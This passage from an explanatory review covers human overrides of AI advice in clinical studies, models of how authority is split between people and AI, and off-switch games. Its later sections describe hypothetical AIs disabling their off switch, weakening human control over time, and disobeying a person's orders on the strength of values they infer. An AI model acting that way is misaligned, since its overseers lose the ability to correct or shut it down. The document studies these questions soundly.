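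Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the table, an override is good if the clinician kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and bad if the clinician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
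|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

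Clinicians improved in all seven studies, but only the last three show synergy. Those are also the only three in which the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that users come to rely too heavily on an AI that is much better than they are, and stop correcting its mistakes.

The counts suggest instead that clinicians relied on the AI too little. In the knee study, radiologists who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 91 percent of the time, so they were still correcting it. But they also kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. In the other three failures, clinicians likewise resisted about 85 percent of the bad advice and between 59 and 66 percent of the good advice. The trap is still real for stubborn doctors as well as lazy ones, because a better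 AI leaves them fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to overrule a correct answer.

The three successes should be read with some caution. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from seven orthopaedists and only 12 images. That study also violates the assumption that clinicians keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. In ten cases both were wrong and the clinician then found the right answer, while in 16 cases both were right and the clinician switched to a wrong one. Five of the seven studies, including all four failures, used a simulated AI, so they are better evidence about how clinicians respond to advice than about how good the advice is.

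People are most likely to be right to override an AI when they have information the AI lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The doctor who saw the woman with the nodule struggle for breath on the stairs may have such information. In most experiments, clinicians have little chance to use information of this kind, because they look at the same images as the AI and nobody meets a patient. These experiments may therefore understate what a doctor's final say contributes in a clinic.

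### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, bring together the largest body of evidence so far. They update their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which mostly covered non-generative systems. The update covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Both papers report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

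| Comparison | 2024 result | 2026 result | Basis of the 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Human with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 | 171 effect sizes |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. The negative figures mean that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The pattern held for both older prediction software and generative AI.

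The second row is much less reliable than the first, because fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI working alone. Experimenters who measure the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured averages is often higher partly by luck.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, including the search, the screening and the extraction of numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more. They acknowledge that these checks can't rule out errors shared by both agents. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English. The results on augmentation are asymmetric, possibly because small studies with weak effects went unpublished. They also excluded simple predictive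 models, so the new averages don't cover a benefits agency's risk score.

Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so an average leaves out a lot. AI improved people's performance most where it was better than they were, mainly in tasks that called for a decision. People gained less where the two were closer in ability, as in creative tasks. Combinations also did better, by both standards, when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the earlier example in which radiologists found nodules more reliably than software, while an AI could be better at assessing them. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, because studies that divided the labour may have differed in other ways too.

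### Over-reliance and mistaken override

A human with the final say can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (mistaken override). In several recent studies, mistaken override did more damage, although warnings about AI in medicine are often about over-reliance.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), Yi, Chae and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. Three months later, the clinicians diagnosed the same images in a new order, with an AI's answers on the screen. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right 95 percent of the time.

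| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% |

Every group improved with the AI's help but remained less accurate than the AI. The professors had been the best diagnosticians without AI, but the senior residents overtook them because the residents accepted its answers more often. When the AI's answer differed from their earlier one, clinicians were right in 379 of the 395 cases where they accepted it, but in only 33 of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors who rejected the AI's answer were right more often than junior residents who did so, but still less than half the time.

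In the 1,300 assessments, clinicians with AI were right 1,171 times, and the AI's answers would have been right 1,235 times. Bad overrides explain only part of the gap. In 33 assessments, a clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the right answer, probably because people do not always read an image the same way twice.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Everyone worked without AI in the first session and with it in the second, so some of the gain could come from practice or memory. Yi and colleagues also discarded every image on which two expert otologists disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases and made both the clinicians and the AI look better. The typical assessment took three seconds, and a doctor who took longer or could examine the patient might make better decisions about when to override the AI.

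Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, separate the two kinds of failure more clearly. They had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can turn into cancer, with and without AI. Of 1,034 decisions, the endoscopists got 69 percent right without AI and 74 percent right with it, while the AI's advice was correct in 85 percent.

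The endoscopists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 20 times, and 11 times they dropped a right answer that the AI shared. In the 240 cases where an endoscopist was wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopist switched to the right answer 86 times and kept the wrong one 154 times. In interviews afterwards, they often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right". That feeling was usually a poor guide in this study, though such a feeling might reflect real experience that a doctor can't put into words.

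Mistaken overrides outnumbered cases of over-reliance partly because the AI was usually right, which left few wrong answers to rely on. With a worse AI, or with patients unlike those it learned from, over-reliance could easily become the more common mistake. The endoscopists could barely tell good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they gave in 29 percent of the time, almost as often as they accepted good advice (36 percent).

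The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. In the meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it did. But Berger and colleagues found that explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Explanations also did not make expert dermatologists more accurate than the AI's answer alone had. Campagner and colleagues warn that an explanation may just be persuasive. They would prefer the AI to show how reliable it is on the particular case, or to suggest alternative diagnoses.

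### Who answers first

If people cling to answers they have already given, it might be better to show them the AI's answer first, but they may then adjust it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology study, found that experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates. They did so whether the AI's figure was better or worse than theirs, and time pressure appeared to increase its influence.

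For the woman with the nodule, weighting both estimates equally would turn the doctor's 30 percent and the AI's 12 percent into 21 percent. That is sensible if the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent. It underweights the AI's estimate if its past estimates were better, as they were at her hospital, and overweights it if the doctor knows that her case is unusual.

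Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, report an experiment on the order of decisions. Participants had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. In the AI-first condition, the AI marked the objects and a participant checked its work. In the human-first condition, the participant answered first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed. Participants made errors in about 20 percent of cases when the AI went first and 30 percent when they did. (One summary table in the paper has these two figures the other way round, but the detailed counts and the discussion both favour AI-first.)

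The same experiment also shows that adding an AI can make people's decisions worse. With six or eight seconds to decide, participants without AI made errors 15 percent of the time, a lower rate than in either condition with AI. With ten seconds, the error rate without AI was 38 percent, which is odd because extra time should not increase errors.

Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI did best by itself, with an error rate of 11.3 percent. However, they calculated this figure from the AI's average precision, a standard measure of object detection, whereas for humans they counted the share of wrong answers. Their counts for the AI-first condition suggest that the human final say helped slightly. Participants accepted 2,213 correct markings and changed others, ending up right 496 times and wrong 386 times. Even if all 386 had been right before the change, the AI would have been right in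 only 77 percent of the cases, against 80 percent after the participants' corrections.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues varied whether an AI or a radiologist read a mammogram first. A second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The final decisions were right 80.8 percent of the time when the AI read first and 85.0 percent when a radiologist did. The AI was the weaker first reader in this study because it raised more false alarms, and the second readers did not overrule them all.

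Yet the radiologists' final say did remove many errors. The AI alone was right only 74.0 percent of the time. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the radiologists would overturn its opinion were about twice as high if it was the AI rather than a colleague. They corrected 19.1 percent of first-reader mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was the AI or a colleague, and 13.6 percent when they did not. A hospital that hides this information may therefore weaken the radiologists' check on mistakes.

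These studies do not settle which order is best, since they differ in the task, the AI and the time pressure. One practical argument for letting doctors answer first is that if they record their answers before seeing the AI's, the hospital can later count their good and bad overrides. If the AI always goes first, nobody can tell whether a doctor agreed with it or just went along.

### Two independent answers and a second human

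Another solution is to stop asking people to judge advice. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a human and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who also judges the case independently, breaks the tie.

If both humans have accuracy p and all three judge independently, the accuracy of this method is

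pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

If the first doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the method is right 92.8 percent of the time, and the second doctor has to look at only the 26 cases in 100 where the first doctor and the AI disagree. The method works for the same reason that a weighted vote does. Each doctor's odds of being right are 4 to 1, so the odds for two doctors who agree are 16 to 1, which is better than the AI's 9 to 1. If the AI's accuracy rose above about 94 percent, its odds would exceed 16 to 1, and it would do better alone.

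In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average. When the AI was right and the first human was wrong, the second human, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people who received AI advice accepted it in that situation. But the second human was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes, rejecting only 47 percent of them.

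The second human was right in 71 percent of disputes when the AI was right, but in only 47 percent when the AI was wrong. With independent errors, the two rates would have been equal, so the cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, which takes away much of the benefit. The first human and the AI disagreed in about a third of all cases. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was right in roughly 21 of these disputes and wrong in 13. By these averages, the second human settled about 21 disputes correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with AI advice and 21 for always siding with the AI. The method therefore clearly beat advice, but across the ten datasets overall it appears to have done about as well as the AI alone.

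A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compared the method with a majority vote among three humans. The method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. It beat both the AI and the human majority when the AI was slightly better than the humans and their errors overlapped little.

The confirmation tree fails when people are bad at the task. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. A second person could not break ties reliably, and some groups who saw the AI's answer with an explanation did better than the confirmation tree. Similarly, for a doctor of low accuracy, having a highly accurate colleague break ties was 17 points better than getting AI advice, but having another weak doctor do it was 1 point worse. A hospital would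 do well to save its best specialists for disputed cases.

The comparison favours the confirmation tree in two ways. The tree uses an extra human in 22 to 49 percent of cases, whereas the person with AI advice works alone, so part of its advantage comes from a second person's judgement. Berger and colleagues also assembled the results from existing answers, so no tie-breaker knew that a case was in dispute. Doctors who know this may behave differently.

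The method also takes the final say away from the first doctor. The AI and a colleague can outvote him, and if he and the AI make the same mistake, no second doctor sees the case. No particular human therefore controls the decision, even though at least one has approved it.

### A test on 50,000 women

British breast screening already works in a similar way. Two readers look at each mammogram, and if they disagree, other readers arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if a Google AI replaced the second reader. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, excluded some unsuitable for the AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate the disputed cases again. (One centre also arbitrated cases in which both readers wanted to recall the woman.) Several of the researchers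 worked at Google.

After arbitration, the version with AI detected 49.2 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8 percent of healthy women, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 percent for two human readers. The detection rates look low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared during the following three years or at the next screening. The AI reduced ordinary human readings by 46 percent but increased arbitrations by 53 percent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar trade-off in another large study, where overall reading time fell by 32.1 percent but readings for arbitration rose by 60.3 percent.

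Unlike the tie-breakers in the confirmation tree, the arbitrators could see what the AI had marked. They overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 80 of these women, the original screening had also missed the cancer, so following the AI might have led to an earlier diagnosis. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 34 percent of the cancers that doctors found at the next screening. After arbitration, only 8 percent were still flagged.

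Calling all 93 decisions mistakes would be unfair. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue there had judged that spot correctly. But in another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer.

Without arbitration, the AI and the first reader together would have cleared only 88.2 percent of healthy women. Arbitration raised this to 96.8 percent, which spared about 3,900 women a needless recall. In the same cases, the arbitrators also dismissed about 117 cancers that the AI, the first reader or both had flagged. If accuracy means the share of women who got the right decision, the human final say improved it greatly.

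### Decisions without an answer key

That measure counts a needless recall and a missed cancer as equally bad, and few women would. The arbitrators avoided about 33 needless recalls for each flagged cancer they dismissed. A woman who thinks an earlier diagnosis is worth 50 needless recalls would have wanted them to intervene less, while one who thinks it is worth 10 would be glad they intervened. The trial's results can inform this choice, but they can't determine which woman is right.

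All of these studies score decisions against a reference answer, which comes from a tissue sample, years of follow-up or the agreement of experts. Yi and colleagues made scoring possible by removing the images on which their experts disagreed, but this also removed the cases in which a doctor's judgment might have mattered most. There is no reference answer for whether to do a biopsy now or wait three months.

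The experiments therefore test the operator's final say over a question of fact. They give a hospital some reason to doubt that a doctor should freely overrule an AI with a better record of estimating the chance of cancer, unless the doctor has information the AI lacks. They don't show who should weigh the outcomes, and they leave out other purposes a human final say may have, such as meeting a legal duty of oversight or giving the patient someone who must answer for the decision.

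Suppose the AI recommends a biopsy and the doctor cancels it because the patient has decided to wait. An experiment that compared his decision with the pathology report might count it as a bad override, even though he was respecting her choice.

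## Models of when to hand over a decision

Most experiments treat a doctor's skill as fixed and test whether letting him overrule the AI improves the result. But his accuracy depends partly on how carefully he reads a scan, and he may read it less carefully if the AI's answer will stand anyway. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of such reactions. In each model, they work out who should decide by maximizing somebody's payoff, so the answer depends on whose payoff they count.

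### Initiative and control

In the model by Aghion and Tirole, a principal, such as the head of a company, and an agent, such as a division manager, can carry out one project or none. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her and βb to the agent. The agent's favourite is worth b to him and αB to her. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the fractions of their best payoffs that the principal and the agent get from each other's favourite project. At first neither party can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that neither would pick one at random. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth.

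If the principal keeps formal authority, she picks her own favourite whenever she is informed. This wastes the agent's work, so he does less of it. If she delegates, he searches harder, but she sometimes gets only the benefit of his preferred option (αB) when she could have had the larger benefit of her own (B). An overloaded principal can do better than one with time to spare, because her agent knows that she will rarely overrule him.

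Authority also affects what the agent reports. Suppose he knows something that would make the principal's own search easier. If he has formal authority, he gains by telling her, because she may find a good project when he finds none. If she has formal authority, he gains only if β is greater than his chance of finding his own favourite project.

### Effort when an AI can decide

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the principal's own search with an AI. With probability E, which they call the AI's capability, it learns what every project is worth. It then recommends or picks the organisation's favourite. The game has four steps:

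1. The organisation gives formal authority to the AI or to a human employee.
2. The human chooses his effort e, which is also his chance of learning what the projects are worth. The effort costs him g(e).
3. The party without authority reports what it has found. It can leave things out but cannot lie.
4. The party with authority chooses a project.

The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Organisation | Human |
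|---|---|---|
| Human has authority | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) |
| AI has authority | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

If the human has authority, finding his favourite project gets him b instead of the Eβb he could expect from the AI's suggestion, so extra effort brings him (1 − Eβ)b per unit. If the AI has authority, his discovery matters only when the AI has found nothing, so extra effort brings him (1 − E)b per unit. Since β is at most 1, he never works harder under the AI's authority than under his own, and he usually works less. Athey and colleagues compare this drop in effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

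Suppose that B and b are both 1, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and an effort of e lowers the payoff of whoever makes it by e²/2. The human's best effort is then 1 − 0.5E if he has authority and 1 − E if the AI has it.

| AI capability | Who has authority | Human's effort | Organisation's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Human | 0.70 | 0.810 | 0.545 |
| 0.6 | AI | 0.40 | 0.744 | 0.380 |
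| 0.9 | Human | 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.601 |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.455 |

When the AI's capability is 0.6, the organisation gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 if the human has authority, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.744 if the AI does. If the human kept working at 0.7 under the AI's authority, the organisation would get 0.852. Giving the AI authority therefore adds 0.042 through better choices, but subtracts 0.108 because human effort falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

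The AI should get authority once its capability passes 0.875. (The working paper also gives a shortcut for cost functions like this one, which would favour the AI at every capability in the example. It appears to invert the ratio between the two levels of effort, and the paper's own payoff equations contradict it.)

In this example, an AI with a capability of 0.6 makes the organisation worse off whoever has authority. Without an AI, the human would make the maximum effort, always find his favourite project and earn the organisation 0.9. That result depends on effort being a small burden for him. If the burden were twice as large, he would succeed only half the time on his own and earn the organisation 0.45. The same AI would raise this to 0.705 with the human in charge. The capability at which the AI should take over would still be 0.875.

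Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. But having authority doesn't guarantee that a person will use it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person can rationally follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Suppose a doctor gains 1 from a right answer, loses 1 from a wrong one, and loses 0.2 through the effort of working the case out himself. The effort is worthwhile for him only if it makes him more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI. A doctor who would be right 90 percent of the time should then accept the answers of an AI that is right 82 percent of the time. His patient would be better off if he made the effort, because the patient bears none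 of it and suffers most of the harm from a wrong answer.

### Four types of AI

If a better AI makes people work less, an organisation may not want the best AI it can get. Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI that the organisation might choose.

| Type | Who has authority | AI the organisation wants | When this pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The best available | The AI is very capable and has little bias |
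| Augmentation | Human | The best available | The AI is fairly weak, the human largely shares the organisation's aims, and a better AI hardly reduces his effort |
| Unreliable | AI | One less capable than it could be | The AI is fairly strong, the human's aims differ, and a better AI greatly reduces his effort |
| Antagonistic | Human | One biased towards projects the human dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the human largely shares the organisation's aims, and a better AI greatly reduces his effort |

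The antagonistic type is the strangest, because the organisation can gain by making the AI's recommendations worse for the human. In one example, the human has authority and the AI has a capability of 0.6. The organisation changes the AI so that half of its recommendations are for a project worth 0.9 to the organisation but only 0.1 to the human. This gives the human more reason to find a project himself. His effort rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and the organisation's payoff rises from 0.81 to 0.84, while his own payoff falls from 0.545 to 0.516.

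The unreliable type is harder to justify. With the quadratic costs of the example, the organisation's payoff first falls and then rises as the AI improves, so it should use either the best AI available or none. Deliberately choosing a mediocre AI is the better choice only if effort responds to the AI's quality in some other way.

Both types also rely on the model's narrow focus on authority. Athey and colleagues leave out pay and other incentives, which an organisation could use to reward careful work directly. In a hospital, that would surely be better than giving doctors an AI that is wrong on purpose, since some of its mistakes would harm patients.

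Evidence on authority at work is still limited. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 dealt with how decision authority is allocated.

### Costs, learning and switching

Later models relax some of the assumptions of Athey and colleagues (2020), who treated an AI's search as free once the system was built. Language models now often do better when they generate more text as they reason, and that text costs money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent who secretly chooses which language model to run and how much text it may generate, and a client who designs a contract that rewards good answers. An AI provider can therefore save effort too, by quietly using a cheaper model. The paper's main analysis assumes that the client can check answers without effort or expense, which is seldom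 true of a medical estimate.

Athey and colleagues also assumed that everyone knows the AI's capability. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead has the organisation continually adjust an AI's authority as evidence about the AI accumulates. In the worked example, the organisation at first considers every level of capability equally likely. If the AI succeeds in 18 of its first 20 attempts, the organisation should estimate its capability at 0.864 and leave the human in charge. If it succeeds in 45 of 50, its success rate is still 90 percent, but the longer record is better evidence, so the estimate is 0.885 and the AI should take over.

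*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a process that passes between a human and an AI, with a fee for each switch. Quadrupling the fee cut the average number of switches from 1.34 to 0.91 when the AI started in control, and from 1.92 to 0.66 when the human did. When human control cost more, humans were in control less of the time and there were more incidents. A hospital that leaves its doctors too little time to step in may see the same pattern, though these results come from a simulation.

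### The off-switch game

In all these models, people can take authority back from an AI. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an AI would have an incentive to let them. An AI that pursues a fixed goal could do better by disabling its off switch, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the AI is switched off.

The game has one human and one AI, which the paper calls a robot. The AI can take a particular action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both always receive the same payoff, but only the human knows whether the action would be good for her.

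Suppose the AI puts a probability of 0.6 on the action being worth +10 to her and 0.4 on it being worth −8.

- If the AI acts at once, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- If it waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, and the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting is better by 3.2, the expected loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI of this kind never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human. It does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her.

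Real people make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6(1 − q) − 3.2q = 6 − 9.2q

Waiting is worth more than the 2.8 from acting at once as long as q, the human's error rate, is below about 35 percent. This limit falls sharply as the AI becomes more confident. If it puts a probability of 0.95 on the good outcome, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9q, so the human may err in only about 4 percent of cases. An AI that is certain has reason to wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

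They also derive a formula for a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the AI's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²S − |μ|C

S is how sharply the human's chance of approving the action rises, on average, as its value to her rises. C is the chance that she reverses the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because her interruptions are not random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the AI is unsure and the human's answers are informative.

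An AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, so designers have reason not to make an AI as unsure as possible. The game also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the human's payoff. In the first example, if the time and trouble of each question reduced her payoff by more than 3.2, the AI should stop asking even if she never made a mistake. The proof that the AI would leave its off switch alone applies only if its goal really is the human's payoff, and it doesn't show how to build such an AI.

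### When each side knows something

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge, but the doctor and the AI in the lung case each know things that the other does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If one side, whether human or AI, knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss, even if it does not know everything about the case.

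When a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't, the best arrangement can be for each to decide some of the cases. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system her computer runs. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Human's system | Old code | New code |
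|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, without being able to say which code it has, the human should agree only if she has the new system. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The second policy does better, even though running old code is sometimes a mistake, because any such mistake would be small.

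Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the human and the AI communicate a little, can make it optimal for the AI to defer less often. This makes it harder to design an AI that defers. The payoff doesn't fall, but anyone who values human control for its own sake may still dislike the AI deferring less.

More recent papers add penalties and repeated decisions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses between acting and asking while the human chooses between trusting it and checking. The off-switch game is the special case in which the human always checks and can only approve the action or shut the AI down. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private information and penalizes asking and checking. In one case, an AI that asks about everything does worse than one that asks only about doubtful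 proposals, because the human can't tell from being asked which are doubtful and may stop good proposals along with bad ones.

An AI that runs for months could also weaken human control gradually or set up other AI systems that do not accept it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and adds conditions against both. (A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

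All these games assume that the human has settled preferences. The woman with the nodule would rather wait for her biopsy but isn't sure she should. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI must allow for human preferences that are incomplete, as well as ones it doesn't know. Talking the decision through would probably help this patient more than an off switch would.

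### When obedience costs value

The off-switch game models a single proposal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a human who gives a series of orders, some of them wrong by her own standards. They compare an obedient AI, which carries out each order, with one that infers what she values from all her orders so far and does whatever fits that best.

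Suppose a patient always prefers morning appointments but carelessly asks for the wrong time in 20 percent of her requests. She has asked for mornings four times and an afternoon once, and now she asks for another afternoon. If her mistakes are independent and the AI started with no idea which she preferred, the odds that she really prefers mornings are 16 to 1. An AI that booked a morning would have about a 94 percent chance of being right. An AI that always obeyed her would be right for only 80 percent of her requests.

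Milli and colleagues prove that if an AI's model of a person is correct, acting on what it infers she values does at least as well on average as obeying her. The two do equally well only if she is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the greater the long-run gain from inferring her values, but the gain takes longer to arrive because her mistakes also make her orders less informative.

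The result can reverse if the AI's model leaves out something the patient cares about. Perhaps she asked for afternoons because her husband had treatment on those mornings. An AI that considers only the time of day would treat two sensible requests as mistakes, and she would be better off if it obeyed. In simulations, an AI whose model lacked important features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient one. An AI whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it should have but still did better than the fully obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

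They also propose a way to test whether the AI's model is missing something important. The AI obeys for an initial period and calculates how often it would have followed a first order if it had relied on its own model. With the inference method they recommend, it should nearly always have done so. If not, the model is probably missing something important, and the AI should keep obeying. In their simulations, ten orders were enough for the test to improve results when the model lacked features, and the test did no harm when the model lacked none.

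In this model, any loss from the AI's obedience falls on the person who gives the orders. If she has a right to decide about her own body, that loss doesn't entitle the AI to overrule her. The AI could still ask her whether she meant the afternoon.

### Whose payoff counts

In the model by Athey and colleagues, the organisation chooses whatever is best for itself. At a capability of 0.9, giving the AI authority raises the organisation's payoff by 0.009 and lowers the human's by about 0.146. If the two payoffs are comparable, the human loses more than the organisation gains, but the organisation would still give the AI authority.

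Aghion and Tirole take more account of the agent's interests, because he can refuse the job. Setting effort aside, they compare B(1 − α), the principal's loss when the agent gets his way, with b(1 − β), the agent's loss when the principal gets hers. They therefore advise delegating decisions that matter more to the agent, such as how he dresses. In the worked example the two losses are 0.1 and 0.5, which favours letting the human decide. But the comparison leaves out people outside the organisation. Aghion and Tirole think contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as an order to pollute a river, because of the harm to the employee rather than to people downstream.

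Adding outsiders' losses can change who should decide. Suppose a benefits agency's favourite project is a strict rule that costs claimants L, while the caseworker's favourite costs them nothing. At a capability of 0.9, the agency adopts the strict rule with probability 0.405 if the caseworker has authority and 0.9 if the AI does. Subtracting the claimants' expected losses from the agency's expected payoff gives 0.9 − 0.405L for the caseworker and 0.909 − 0.9L for the AI. The caseworker should have authority if L is greater than about 0.018, which is less than 2 percent of what the rule is worth to the agency.

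Counting the effects on outsiders can also favour the AI. Athey and colleagues mention a hiring manager who may want to discriminate by race or gender. At a capability of 0.6, his favourite project goes ahead with probability 0.7 if he has authority and 0.16 if the AI does. If that project harms rejected applicants by more than about 0.12, the AI should decide, provided it does not also discriminate.

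The goal in the off-switch game is to maximise the payoff of one person, the user who holds the switch. The next table adds a fixed loss for outsiders whenever the action goes ahead, and shows the expected total payoff for the user and outsiders together. In this example, the user never misjudges her own interests, and the outsiders veto any action that harms them.

| Outsiders' loss | AI acts at once | User decides | User decides, but outsiders have a veto |
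|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | −4.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 12 | −9.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

The user allows the action whenever it brings her 10, even if outsiders lose 12. The AI defers to her as the theorem requires, and the combined result is worse than doing nothing. A veto for outsiders prevents this, but it also blocks the action when she would gain 10 and they would lose only 7, unless she can compensate them. Weighting each side by its stake would give the best total in every row, if somebody could measure the stakes honestly.

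Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the human in their game could stand for all of humanity, and they leave adding a second human to future work. Treating everybody as one person hides the conflict between the user and the outsiders. Even with two people, it matters who holds the switch. If the doctor holds it and the AI's goal is his payoff, the AI would defer to him on a biopsy whose risks fall on his patient.

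*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its model, which has one principal and one AI agent. It notes that a real system answers to its user, the platform that runs it, other companies' services and regulators, whose aims conflict. For now, it lets the AI do only what both its internal and external grants of authority permit. This rule protects a family on benefits only if one of the parties granting permission has a reason to refuse on the family's behalf.

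## How symbiotic human-AI teams share authority

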